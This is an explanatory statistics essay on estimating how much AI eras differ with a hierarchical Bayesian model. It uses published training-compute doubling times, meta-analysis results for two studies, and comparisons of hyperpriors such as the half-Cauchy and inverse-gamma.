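# Estimating how much AI eras differ when there are only two or three of them

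## What does a hierarchical model of AI eras assume?

Histories of artificial intelligence usually divide the field's past into eras. The most common dividing line falls around 2010 to 2012, when deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began to displace older methods. Some forecasters measure how fast AI progressed in each era, for instance how quickly the computing power behind leading systems grew. Others estimate the chance that a given year of an era would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. Both kinds of forecaster must decide how much the eras resemble one another. The more the eras differ, the less relevant decades of older evidence are to the present, and the more the next era could differ from this one.

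A hierarchical model turns that decision into a quantity to estimate. It treats the eras as draws from one population of possible eras with standard deviation τ (tau). This between-era standard deviation is the typical distance of an era's true rate from the average of all possible eras. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) applies the same kind of model to eight schools that each ran a coaching programme for the SAT, the American college admission test. There, the corresponding quantity measures how much the effect of coaching varied between schools. AI forecasters have fewer groups to work with, only two or three eras.

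### Three eras of training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. It is only a rough proxy for capability because it measures an input to AI progress, but it has the longest usable record. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) collected 123 milestone systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn from data, have reported experimental results, advance the state of the art and show some mark of importance, such as more than 1,000 citations. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute over time in each of three groups and converted the slopes into doubling times.

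| Era | Period | Systems | Doubling time (months) | 95% interval (months) | y: natural log of doubling time | s: standard error of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-deep-learning | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 | 17.0 to 29.3 | 3.06 | 0.14 |
| Deep learning | 2010 to 2022 | 72 | 5.7 | 4.3 to 9.0 | 1.74 | 0.19 |
| Large-scale | late 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.29 | 0.20 |

The last two columns are the published figures converted to a log scale, where equal distances mean equal ratios, so a fall in the doubling time from 20 months to 10 counts as much as a fall from 10 to 5. The gap of 1.32 between the first two eras, the deep-learning break in these data, corresponds to growth 3.7 times as fast. A growth rate is the inverse of a doubling time, so taking logs of rates instead would flip the signs and leave every spread unchanged. The within-era standard error s is the width of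 the log interval divided by 3.92, because a 95% interval under a normal distribution spans 3.92 standard errors. This is an approximation, since the published intervals stretch further towards long doubling times than towards short ones.

Sevilla and colleagues saw no sudden jump at the first boundary and chose 2010 on historical grounds. Researchers were by then training large networks on graphics processors, and several deep networks had beaten their competitors before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that many histories take as the starting point. Moving the boundary to 2012 hardly changes the estimates. The earlier doubling time becomes 19.6 months and the later one remains 5.7 months.

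The evidence for the third era is weaker. Sevilla and colleagues date its start to the Go-playing system AlphaGo in late 2015, when large companies began to spend far more on single systems than the earlier trend would have predicted. They picked out the unusually large systems by eye, then set a numerical threshold that reproduced the selection. The resulting trend overlaps the deep-learning trend instead of replacing it, so the second and third eras share about six years. Looser thresholds made little difference to the doubling time, but among systems that set a new record for compute, growth was about equally fast before and after September 2015. Sevilla and colleagues allow that the apparent slowdown may be noise, and say they are "not confident" in the distinction between large-scale and regular-scale systems. Epoch AI's summary of the work, *Compute trends across three eras of machine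 learning* (2022), lists the three-era division among its "more speculative" contributions.

The standard errors also depend on which systems the regression includes. For the same years, 2010 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues ran a second regression on 77 regular-scale systems. It gives nearly the same doubling time, 5.6 months, but a much narrower interval of 5.1 to 6.2 months. With that interval, s for the deep-learning era would be about 0.05 instead of 0.19.

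This division into eras dates from 2022. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks such trends, has since estimated that frontier training compute grows by a factor of four to five each year, and its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* reports a further speed-up in several capability measures around the reasoning models of 2024. The 2022 figures are still a convenient worked example because they come with intervals and a documented method.

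### The two-level model

Bayesian statistics starts from a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing the data. The likelihood gives the probability of the observed data under each possible value of that quantity. By Bayes's theorem, multiplying the two and rescaling the product to sum to one gives the posterior, the belief after seeing the data. People with quite different priors end up with similar posteriors when the likelihood has a sharp peak, but if it is nearly flat, the posterior looks much like the prior.

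The hierarchical model applies this at two levels. For each era j:

y_j ~ Normal(θ_j, s_j²)

θ_j ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

The first line describes measurement error. The estimate y_j scatters around the era's true log doubling time θ_j with standard error s_j, because each era supplies a limited number of systems and their compute figures are also estimates. The second line describes variation between eras, whose true values scatter around a common average μ with standard deviation τ. Both μ and τ are unknown and need priors. The prior on τ, called the hyperprior, has unusual influence with so few eras. *Priors for Group-Level Variance*, a set of lecture notes, points out that a small number of groups may hold little information about the spread between them.

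According to Gelman, hierarchical models are appealing because the data help set the prior for each group. A forecaster doesn't have to decide in advance how relevant the years before 2010 are to the present. The model estimates this from how much the eras differ, as far as the data allow.

The model takes each s_j as known, though the two regressions for the deep-learning era show that it can vary almost fourfold with the choice of systems. It also treats the measurement errors of different eras as independent. This is doubtful for the second and third compute trends, because reclassifying one borderline system changes both estimates. The normal distribution in the second line has thin tails, so an era more than three τ away from the average should turn up only about once in 370 draws. A forecaster who thinks extreme eras are more common than that would need a distribution with heavier tails.

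### Exchangeability

The assumption most open to dispute is that the eras are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels would not change what the forecaster believes before seeing any data. The joint distribution of their rates, p(θ₁, θ₂, θ₃), stays the same under every reordering of the three. The forecaster can still be sure that the rates differ a great deal, as long as nothing known beforehand suggests which era is the fast one.

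Many people think they do know something of that kind. Anyone who expects each new AI paradigm to bring faster growth than the last would refuse to swap the labels "first" and "third", so the second line of the model is wrong for them as it stands. The boundaries are a separate problem because Sevilla and colleagues placed theirs partly where the plotted trend changed. Eras divided that way will tend to differ more than eras divided at dates chosen without looking at the data.

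Economic history has a clear example of groups that are not exchangeable. Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fits two million years of world output with three modes of growth (hunting, farming and industry), each about a hundred times as fast as the one before. The three growth rates are not exchangeable, because you could nearly guess each mode's speed from its place in the order. Hanson therefore extrapolates from the transitions between modes instead. He concludes that a far faster mode might arrive within a century, but this holds only if the relative changes in a new transition are likely to resemble those in the old ones, a condition quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. That condition is close to a judgement that the transitions are exchangeable.

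A forecaster could do the same for AI and model the log ratio between successive eras. This would leave only two data points, since three eras contain two transitions. Compute growth also didn't speed up at each transition, as growth did in Hanson's data. It became 3.7 times as fast at the first transition, but the doubling time in the large-scale trend is 1.7 times as long as in the deep-learning trend. If the third trend is an artefact of how the systems were sorted, only one transition remains.

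### Pooling

Once a forecaster accepts the second line of the model, data from one era can help estimate the rates of the others. Complete pooling assumes that τ is zero and all eras share one true rate. Applied to the three compute trends, with each weighted by its precision, it gives a common doubling time of about 12.5 months, which is outside the published intervals for both the pre-deep-learning and the deep-learning era. No pooling corresponds to an infinite τ, and each era's estimate uses only that era's data. Partial pooling lies in between and pulls each era's estimate part of the way towards the average.

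How far it pulls follows from Bayes's theorem. Suppose for the moment that μ and τ are known. There are then two pieces of information about θ_j, the era's own estimate y_j with variance s_j² and the population average μ with variance τ². The posterior mean weights each by its precision, which is one divided by its variance:

posterior mean = (y_j/s_j² + μ/τ²) / (1/s_j² + 1/τ²)

Multiplying top and bottom by s_j²τ² simplifies this to

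posterior mean = w·y_j + (1 − w)·μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + s_j²)

The pooling weight w is the weight the model gives to an era's own estimate. It is near 1 when the differences between eras are much larger than the measurement error, near 0 when they are much smaller, and exactly one half when τ = s.

An era's own data might suggest a doubling time of 6 months with s = 0.2, in a population whose average is 12 months. If τ is also 0.2, then w = 0.04/(0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5, and the pooled estimate is midway between 6 and 12 on the log scale, at about 8.5 months. If τ is 0.6 and the era's data are the same, w rises to 0.36/0.40 = 0.9 and the pooled estimate is about 6.4 months.

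### The present era and the next one

A forecaster wants such a model to estimate the rate of the present era, θ_j for the latest j, and the rate of an era not yet seen. Projections that assume current conditions will last use the present era's rate. The unseen era's rate matters if a new method or constraint could change the trend before the forecast date. An unseen era has no y_j to weigh against the average, so its rate is a new draw from Normal(μ, τ²).

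The two quantities respond to τ very differently, as the same example shows when τ takes four values and the average stays at 12 months:

| τ | Pooling weight w | Present era, pooled estimate (months) | Next era, 95% range (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 11.5 | 10.9 to 13.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 8.5 | 8.1 to 17.8 |
| 0.6 | 0.90 | 6.4 | 3.7 to 38.9 |
| 1.2 | 0.97 | 6.1 | 1.1 to 126 |

Once τ is well above s, the estimate for the present era changes little as τ grows. Doubling τ from 0.6 to 1.2 moves it by about a third of a month. The range for the next era keeps widening, and at τ = 1.2 it runs from a doubling every five weeks to one every ten years. A forecaster who cares only about the current trend therefore needs only a rough value of τ, provided that the era's own data are good, but a forecast across a change of era depends mostly on τ.

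In practice μ and τ are uncertain as well. The usual remedy is the posterior predictive distribution, which is simulated by repeatedly drawing μ and τ from their posterior and then drawing a new era from the normal distribution they define. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) predicts next year's hard-disk failures this way, with a random effect for a year that has not happened yet. With three precisely measured eras, uncertainty about μ alone raises the standard deviation for a new era from τ to about 1.15τ.

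No published AGI forecast appears to fit an explicit hierarchical prior over AI eras. A review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), groups the existing methods into expert surveys, prediction markets, models centred on compute, and scenario analysis. The closest is a 2021 report by Tom Davidson for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which forecasts AGI within a simple Bayesian framework, using inputs from common sense and the record of other technologies. Its hyperprior assigns probabilities to different distributions for the arrival of AGI rather than to eras.

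Two analyses of AI capabilities data are related to a hierarchical model of eras, but neither pools across eras. Both use data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that measures the length of software task that an AI system completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyse the data with a model whose second level has the same form as the one above. Their groups are 79 families of related tasks, and they fit the model without using the AI systems' release dates. The post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* examines the trend over time by comparing four curves that fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

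Forecasters make this judgement anyway, but informally. A forecaster who uses only data from 2012 onward in effect sets τ to infinity, and one who fits a single trend line from the 1950s to the present in effect sets it to zero.

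## Why can two or three eras not show how much eras differ?

A forecaster who estimates τ from two or three eras, instead of fixing it at zero or infinity, may find that values more than ten times apart fit equally well. Each value of τ implies how far apart the eras' estimates should lie, and it fits better the more closely this matches the observed estimates.

### One gap between two eras

The calculation starts by averaging out the eras' true rates. Measurement error and the variation between eras are independent, so their variances add:

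y_j ~ Normal(μ, s_j² + τ²)

With two eras, μ appears in both estimates and cancels from the gap between them, d = y₁ − y₂. The variances add once more:

d ~ Normal(0, S² + 2τ²), where S² = s₁² + s₂²

For a forecaster with no prior view of μ, this gap is the only evidence on τ that two eras provide. A weighted average of y₁ and y₂ helps to estimate μ, but the forecaster has nothing to compare it with. If the forecaster knew μ from other evidence, each era's distance from μ would be a separate piece of evidence on τ.

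The marginal likelihood of τ is the probability density that the last formula assigns to the observed gap, treated as a function of τ:

L(τ) = [2π(S² + 2τ²)]^(−1/2) · exp(−d² / (2(S² + 2τ²)))

A larger τ makes a large gap less surprising, which raises the exponential factor. It also spreads probability over many other gaps that did not occur, which lowers the factor in front. The two effects balance where S² + 2τ² equals d², so the best-fitting value is

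τ² = (d² − S²)/2

When the gap is smaller than S, this expression is negative, but a variance cannot be negative. The likelihood is then highest at τ = 0 and falls as τ increases, so the estimate is zero.

Medical statisticians know the formula from meta-analysis, which statistically combines several studies of one question. Their standard model is the two-level model with studies in place of eras, and τ measures how much a treatment's true effect varies between studies. They have several estimators of τ, which can give considerably different results. With only two studies, however, the main ones all reduce to the formula above, as Friede, Röver and colleagues (2016) point out in *Meta-analysis of two studies in the presence of heterogeneity*.

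### The two ends of the likelihood

For any number of eras J, Röver (2017), in *Bayesian random-effects meta-analysis using the bayesmeta R package*, derives the marginal likelihood with μ averaged out under a flat prior:

L(τ) ∝ ∏ (s_j² + τ²)^(−1/2) · [Σ 1/(s_j² + τ²)]^(−1/2) · exp(−½ Σ (y_j − μ̂)² / (s_j² + τ²))

The product and the sums run over the J eras, and μ̂ is the average of the estimates, each weighted by 1/(s_j² + τ²).

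At τ = 0 the likelihood may be tiny, but it is never zero, because every s_j is positive and so nothing in this expression becomes zero or infinite. Gelman concludes that the data can never rule out a group-level variance of zero. Two unequal era estimates don't prove that the eras differ, since measurement error alone could have produced them. Röver, Bender and colleagues (2020), in *On weakly informative prior distributions for the heterogeneity parameter*, contrast the hierarchical model with the simpler problem of estimating the variance of numbers observed without error, where two unequal numbers do prove that the variance is positive.

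When τ is much larger than every s_j, each of the J factors in the product is about 1/τ, the factor with the sum grows in proportion to τ, and the exponential is close to 1. The likelihood therefore falls in proportion to τ to the power −(J − 1). Doubling τ in this range divides the likelihood by about 2 with two eras, 4 with three, and 128 with eight groups, as in Gelman's study of coaching programmes. With two eras the likelihood falls so slowly that the area under its tail is infinite, so a uniform prior on τ needs at least three eras to give a usable posterior.

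Gelman refits his model to just three of the eight schools to show how much the number of groups matters. With all eight, the posterior supports values of τ below about 20 points on the test, with a slight tail beyond. With three schools and the same uniform prior, the posterior has an extremely long right tail, including values he considers too high to be reasonable on a test where 100 points would be a realistic upper limit.

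### More systems do not add eras

Collecting more AI systems from each era shrinks s_j, and with enough systems a forecaster would know the gap d between two eras exactly. The standard deviation of the gap would still be √2·τ, so |d| = √2·τ·|z|, where z is a single unobserved draw from a standard normal distribution. There is a 95% chance that |z| lies between 0.031 and 2.24, with 2.5% at each end. Solving for τ gives a 95% interval from 0.32|d| to 22.6|d|. The upper end is about 70 times the lower end, and measuring the two eras more precisely cannot narrow this interval, just as measuring two people's heights more precisely would reveal little about how much height varies in a country.

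J eras leave J − 1 degrees of freedom for estimating τ, one for each independent gap. With three eras and perfect measurement, the upper end of the interval is about 12 times the lower end, compared with about 70 times for two eras. Even with ten or more groups, the estimate is still quite uncertain. *Quantifying, displaying and accounting for heterogeneity in the meta-analysis of RCTs* reports a 95% interval for τ² of 0.004 to 0.147 in a meta-analysis of 17 trials with strong variation between them, so the upper limit for τ is about six times the lower one.

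### Estimates of exactly zero

A forecaster who plugs in the best-fitting τ runs into a further problem, because the estimate is often exactly zero when the true value is not. It is zero whenever |d| is smaller than S. If the true τ is zero, d/S follows a standard normal distribution, and the chance that it lies between −1 and 1 is 68%. For other values of τ the gap has standard deviation √(S² + 2τ²), and the chance becomes

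P(estimate is zero) = 2Φ(S / √(S² + 2τ²)) − 1

where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. This probability falls slowly as τ grows. When τ equals S, it is still 44%.

Friede and colleagues measured the same thing by simulation. They generated pairs of studies with 25, 100 or 400 patients each, in all six possible combinations, with true τ set at values from 0 to 1 on the scale of log odds ratios. On that scale they call 0.5 substantial variation between studies and 1 large. They ran 15,000 simulations and recorded how often the estimate came out as zero:

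| Patients in the two studies | S | τ = 0 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 and 25 | 0.57 | 68% | 67% | 62% | 47% | 29% |
| 25 and 100 | 0.45 | 68% | 65% | 60% | 41% | 23% |
| 25 and 400 | 0.41 | 68% | 65% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
| 100 and 100 | 0.28 | 68% | 63% | 52% | 29% | 15% |
| 100 and 400 | 0.22 | 68% | 61% | 46% | 24% | 13% |
| 400 and 400 | 0.14 | 68% | 53% | 34% | 16% | 8% |

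The S column comes from the assumed standard error of 2/√n for a study with n patients. With these values of S, the formula reproduces every entry to within about one percentage point. S is 0.23 for the pre-deep-learning and deep-learning compute eras, closest to the row with 100 and 400 patients. If τ were 0.5, about a quarter of such pairs of eras would give an estimate of zero for τ.

Positive estimates are also biased. In the simulations, the formula tended to overestimate τ when the true value was 0 or 0.1 and to underestimate it when the true value was 0.5 or 1. Even with perfect measurement, the estimate would be too low 68% of the time, because |d|/√2 is below τ whenever |z| is below 1.

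Friede and colleagues also applied the formula to five pairs of randomised trials of drugs for rare conditions, chosen because the true effects would be expected to vary between trials. The estimate was zero for four of the five pairs. In the trials of romiplostim, a drug for a bleeding disorder, the odds ratios for needing rescue medication were 0.27 and 0.13, a twofold difference. The gap is about 0.75 on the log scale, but the published intervals imply that S is about 0.82, so the formula returns zero.

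Röver cites a survey of the Cochrane Library, a collection of systematic reviews of medical evidence, in which 57% of the estimates of between-study variation were zero. The median meta-analysis there combines only three studies. *A Re-Analysis of the Cochrane Library Data* concludes that such variation is very likely present but undetected, and that a zero estimate should be a cause for concern. In a model of AI eras, a zero estimate would lead to complete pooling, which treats the eras as if they did not differ, even though the zero may be an accident of sampling.

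### Intervals that allow for the uncertainty

Friede and colleagues then tested several ways of computing a 95% interval for μ, the average effect. The traditional method estimates τ, treats that estimate as the true value, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors from the estimate of μ. With two studies, the resulting interval can contain the true average less than 95% of the time even when τ is only 0.1.

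A better-known correction, the Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method, re-estimates the standard error from the scatter of the results and replaces 1.96 with a quantile of Student's t distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. For two studies that quantile is 12.7. The resulting intervals have good coverage when the two studies are similar in size, but they are usually too wide to be useful. Two trials of immunosuppressive drugs for children with liver transplants each found a statistically significant benefit, yet the combined interval for the odds ratio ran from 0 to 129. But when the two estimates are very close together, as they were in the trials of the drug Krystexxa, the estimated scatter is nearly zero and the interval becomes narrower than the traditional one. A modified version avoids this by using whichever standard error is larger, but its intervals are generally too wide to support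 any conclusion.

The same two methods, applied to the first two compute eras, give very different ranges for the average doubling time of all possible eras. The traditional interval runs from 3 to 40 months, and the one based on the t distribution from about two hours to 4,000 years.

Friede and colleagues got more useful results from Bayesian intervals with a half-normal prior on τ, which is the positive half of a normal distribution centred on zero, with a scale of 0.5 or 1.0. These intervals were much shorter than those based on the t distribution, and they covered the true average well as long as τ lay in the range that was plausible under the prior. With the scale of 0.5, coverage was reasonable up to τ = 0.5 and dropped considerably beyond it. Friede and colleagues recommend a Bayesian analysis with a plausible prior because they know of no satisfactory alternative for two studies.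 The intervals are shorter because the prior gives little probability to large values of τ, which two studies cannot rule out. If τ is in fact large, the intervals will miss the true average too often.

### An interval for τ from the compute eras

Sevilla and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for AI compute trends by resampling the data 1,000 times and multiplying every compute estimate by a random factor between one half and two to allow for errors in it. They refitted each trend to every resampled version and took the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

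For the pre-deep-learning and deep-learning eras, d = 1.32 and S = 0.23, so the best-fitting τ is 0.92. A standard way to put an interval around it, the Q-profile method, keeps every value of τ that a test would not reject. *Simulation study of estimating between-study variance and overall effect in meta-analyses* (2019) describes the procedure. The test uses Cochran's Q, the sum of squared distances between the estimates and their weighted average, each divided by s_j² + τ². If the model and the candidate value of τ are correct, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. For two eras

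Q = d² / (S² + 2τ²)

and 95% of the distribution lies between 0.00098 and 5.02. Setting Q to 5.02 gives the lower limit for τ, 0.38. Setting it to 0.00098 gives the upper limit, 30. If τ were 0.38, a typical era's doubling time would differ from the average by a factor of about 1.5. If τ were 30, the factor would be about ten trillion.

The upper limit is too high to believe, but we know that from general knowledge about technology, not from the two estimates. The limit is so high because two draws from a wide population sometimes land close together. If τ were 5, a typical era would be about 150 times faster or slower than the average, yet two eras would still be at least as close as these about 15% of the time.

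Adding the large-scale era gives a best-fitting τ of 0.64 and an interval of about 0.3 to 4.2. At the upper limit, a typical era would still be about 65 times faster or slower than the average. Without that disputed third era, the upper limit goes back to 30.

The table gives the marginal likelihood at several values of τ, as a share of its highest value:

| τ | Two eras | Three eras |
|---|---|---|
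| 0 | 0.000001 | 0.000002 |
| 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 0.001 |

The problem of estimating τ as zero doesn't arise for these eras. The gap between the first two is 5.6 times its standard error, so the likelihood at τ = 0 is only about a millionth of its peak. The only difficulty is ruling out large values of τ. With two eras, τ = 0.38 and τ = 5 fit equally well.

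More precise measurement would hardly narrow the interval. Using the alternative standard error of 0.05 for the deep-learning era changes the two-era interval only from 0.38–30 to 0.41–30.

Both intervals assume that the model is correct. Van Aert, van Assen and Viechtbauer (2019), in *Statistical properties of methods based on the Q‐statistic*, describe Q-profile intervals as exact when the assumptions of the random-effects model hold, but add that those assumptions usually don't hold in practice. For the AI eras, the choice of boundaries violates the assumptions in a way that tends to enlarge the gaps between eras, so the lower limits of 0.38 and 0.3 are probably too high.

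### A known gap and an unknown spread

The compute record is quite informative about the eras that took place, even though these intervals are wide. The 95% interval for the gap between the first two is 0.86 to 1.78 on the log scale, so compute grew between 2.4 and 5.9 times as fast after 2010 as before, if the published intervals are right.

Gelman distinguishes two kinds of standard deviation. The finite-population standard deviation describes the spread of the groups in the data. The superpopulation standard deviation, τ, describes the spread of the whole population they came from, including groups nobody has seen. Gelman notes that the finite-population standard deviation is estimated more precisely, especially when there are few degrees of freedom. He compares the two in an agricultural-style experiment with nine sources of variation, one of which has a single degree of freedom. The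 axis runs to 100 in his plot of the superpopulation values and to 8 in his plot of the finite-population values.

For the first two compute eras, the finite-population standard deviation is the true gap between them divided by √2. Its 95% interval is 0.61 to 1.26, while the interval for τ is 0.38 to 30. A forecaster can therefore be confident that deep learning brought much faster growth in compute and still have almost no evidence about how unusual a change of that size is.

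With so few eras, the probability that any posterior gives to large values of τ comes mostly from the prior. Röver and colleagues warn of the same problem in meta-analyses of few studies. For the first two compute eras, the likelihood at τ = 5 is about a third of the likelihood at τ = 1, but a half-normal prior with scale 1, the wider of the two that Friede and colleagues used, makes τ = 5 about 160,000 times less probable than τ = 1.

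## How much does the choice of hyperprior change the answer?

For the first two compute eras, the posterior median of τ is 0.66, 1.1 or 4.7, depending on which of three hyperpriors from other applications the forecaster copies. A τ of 0.66 means that a typical era's doubling time differs from the average by a factor of about 1.9, while a τ of 4.7 means a factor of about 110.

A hyperprior works only if it gives a proper posterior, meaning one with a finite area under it. The likelihood is positive at τ = 0, and for large τ it falls only as τ to the power −(J − 1), where J is the number of eras. The prior must therefore have a finite area near zero, and its upper tail must be light enough that the prior times the likelihood still has a finite area. An improper prior, one whose own area is infinite, can meet both conditions.

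| Hyperprior | Density of τ, up to a constant | Near zero | Upper tail | Proper posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform on log τ | 1/τ | rises without limit | falls as 1/τ | never |
| Uniform on τ | 1 | flat | flat | from three eras |
| Inverse-gamma(ε, ε) on τ² | τ^(−2ε−1) · exp(−ε/τ²) | drops to zero | almost 1/τ for small ε | yes, for any ε above zero |
| Half-Cauchy, scale A | 1/(1 + τ²/A²) | flat | falls as 1/τ² | yes |
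| Half-normal, scale A | exp(−τ²/(2A²)) | flat | falls faster than exponentially | yes |
| Exponential, mean A | exp(−τ/A) | finite, already falling | falls exponentially | yes |

### Uniform priors

A uniform prior on log τ gives an improper posterior, although it sounds like a fair way to express ignorance about a positive quantity. It treats every doubling of τ as equally likely, whether from 0.001 to 0.002 or from 1 to 2. Near zero the likelihood is almost constant at L(0), so the area under the unnormalised posterior between a tiny value δ and a small value t is about L(0) · ln(t/δ), which grows without limit as δ shrinks. More eras don't help, because the likelihood at zero stays positive. Cutting the prior off at a small positive value makes the posterior proper, but Gelman objects that the result then depends strongly on the cut-off.

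In the compute data this failure would be easy to miss. The likelihood at zero for the first two eras is about a millionth of its peak, so the infinite area near zero would outweigh the rest only once it included values of τ with several hundred thousand zeros after the decimal point. A simulation would never reach values that small, so it would return an ordinary-looking answer even though the posterior doesn't exist.

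A uniform prior on τ causes no trouble near zero, but with only two eras the likelihood falls too slowly at large τ for the posterior to be proper. Capping τ makes the posterior proper, but the result then depends on the cap. For the first two compute eras, the posterior median of τ is 2.9 with a cap of 10, 9.3 with a cap of 100 and 29 with a cap of 1,000. A uniform prior on the variance τ² is worse, because it needs at least four eras to give a proper posterior.

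With only two groups, using a uniform prior on τ with no upper limit amounts to concluding that τ is infinite and not pooling at all. Gelman finds this reasonable in one sense, because two groups give little information about how much to pool, but awkward for a Bayesian, because the prior determines the result before any data are seen. He also shows that this prior overestimates τ on average. If the true τ comes from a uniform distribution on a finite range, a uniform prior on that range is right on average by construction, and extending the prior to infinity can only raise the estimate. With four or five groups, he still worries that the long upper tail will lead to too little pooling.

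Röver and colleagues point out that overestimating τ in a meta-analysis is often less harmful than underestimating it, since it widens the intervals and keeps the studies more separate. This is a fair defence when estimating the average of the studies, but a weaker one when forecasting the next era, because a range from minutes to millennia is useless.

### The inverse-gamma prior

The inverse-gamma prior became popular because it gives each updating step for τ² a closed form in the simulation method that early Bayesian software relied on. A small ε was supposed to make the prior uninformative, and the examples that came with the software package BUGS used ε = 0.001. *Intuitive joint priors for variance parameters* (Fuglstad, Hem and colleagues, 2019) reports that the Stata manual uses the same family with ε = 0.01, and that the statistical package INLA has it as the default, with two unequal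 parameters.

The density in the table shows why the answer never settles down as ε shrinks. Above about √ε the prior behaves like 1/τ, the uniform prior on log τ, and below √ε it drops to zero, so ε acts as a soft version of the lower cut-off. The posterior's area near zero is roughly ½ · L(0) · ln(1/ε) plus a constant, so each hundredfold cut in ε adds the same amount.

This matters when the data allow τ to be near zero, as with the deep-learning and large-scale compute trends. Their doubling times are 0.55 apart on the log scale, about twice the standard error of the gap, and the likelihood at τ = 0 is 45% of its peak. With only those two eras, the inverse-gamma prior gives these results:

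| ε | Posterior median of τ | Posterior probability that τ is below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.48 | 3% |
| 0.001 | 0.35 | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 0.27 | 28% |
| 0.000001 | 0.15 | 45% |

A forecaster who chose the smallest ε to be neutral would almost completely pool the two trends. The choice of ε hardly matters for the pre-deep-learning and deep-learning eras, because the likelihood near zero is so low.

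Gelman demonstrated the problem with the eight SAT coaching programmes, where the uniform prior had supported values of τ up to about 20 points. He tried an inverse-gamma(1, 1) prior on τ² instead. Most of its probability lies between 0.5 and 5 points, where the likelihood is nearly flat, so the posterior took on the shape of the prior. The estimate of τ fell, and the model pooled the schools more strongly. The inverse-gamma(0.001, 0.001) prior has an even sharper peak near zero and distorted the posterior further. Gelman concluded that the uniform prior, the simplest choice, does well with eight schools.

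He also shows that the argument from convenience no longer holds. Writing τ as the product of two auxiliary parameters keeps every updating step in closed form for a wider family, the half-t distributions, which are the positive halves of Student's t distributions centred on zero. The half-Cauchy has one degree of freedom, and the half-normal is the limit as the degrees of freedom grow.

### The half-Cauchy prior

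Gelman switched to a half-Cauchy prior to shorten the posterior's long upper tail in his three-school analysis. He set the scale at 25 points, a little above what he expected τ to be. The prior is high over the range he considered plausible, below 50, and declines gradually above it. The resulting posterior followed the likelihood at low values of τ and lost much of the unrealistic upper tail.

He describes such a prior as weakly informative, meaning that it deliberately contains less information than the analyst has. For example, a half-Cauchy with scale 25 gives τ a 16% chance of exceeding 100 points, his realistic upper limit, before any data come in. He recommends starting with the uniform prior unless there are fewer than about five groups. With fewer, he prefers the half-t family, with a half-Cauchy as a reasonable starting point and a scale that is "high but not off the scale". He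 regards every such prior as provisional. If the posterior looks absurd, the analyst knows something that the prior left out and should add it.

Polson and Scott (2012) make a different case for the half-Cauchy in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*. Since the likelihood does not vanish at τ = 0, they see no reason for the prior to vanish there. An inverse-gamma prior does, which pushes τ upwards exactly where pooling would help most. They also calculated the expected squared error of the group estimates under several priors, for every possible size of the true group effects, and compared it with that of the James–Stein estimator, a classical method that pulls estimates towards a common point to reduce their total error. The half-Cauchy did better than James–Stein when the true effects were small, without doing poorly elsewhere. Other priors in the wider class they studied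 were more accurate than the half-Cauchy when the effects were near zero, but less accurate when they were larger.

This is good evidence for routine work with many groups, but only weak evidence for AI eras. The published curves are for 7 and 15 groups, although Polson and Scott report that other numbers look similar, and the model treats the average of the groups as known. The case is also weaker with very few groups. Gelman cites the classical result that with fewer than three groups, no estimator is at least as accurate as the unpooled estimates whatever the true values are, and more accurate for some of them. Polson and Scott see no "iron-clad reason" to choose the half-Cauchy and expect subjective information to favour other priors in many situations.

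Polson and Scott's default also contains a scale. In their model, the standard deviation between groups is λσ, where σ is the measurement error of a single observation and λ has a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1. Under this prior, groups typically differ by about as much as the noise in one observation. For eras, the closest equivalent would set the scale to the within-era standard error s. But s for the deep-learning era is three quarters smaller in the second regression, and that is no reason to expect eras to differ less. Polson and Scott describe a related difficulty, unequal numbers of observations per group, as an open problem.

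### The half-normal and exponential priors

The half-normal is flat near zero like the half-Cauchy, but its tail is so thin that values several times its scale are practically impossible. Röver and colleagues concentrate on it for meta-analyses of two to five studies because of this shape and because it is simple and familiar. But if the scale is too small, the thin tail can keep the estimate of τ low even when the data point to a large value, whereas a heavy-tailed prior would have less influence.

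The exponential prior is based on the principle of penalised complexity. The analyst starts from the simplest version of the model, here complete pooling with τ = 0, and lets the prior decline at a constant rate with distance from that version. For a normal distribution of group effects, this distance is proportional to τ, so the prior on τ is exponential. Röver and colleagues add that the exponential has maximum entropy for a given prior mean, which makes it roughly the least committed choice.

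That starting point is questionable for AI eras. A preference for τ = 0 makes sense for a random effect that may well be unnecessary, such as a difference between hospitals that nobody has a reason to expect. But a forecaster who divides history into eras already believes that they differ. The preference is mild, though, since the density at τ = A is still 37% of its value at zero, compared with 61% for a half-normal and 50% for a half-Cauchy at their own scales.

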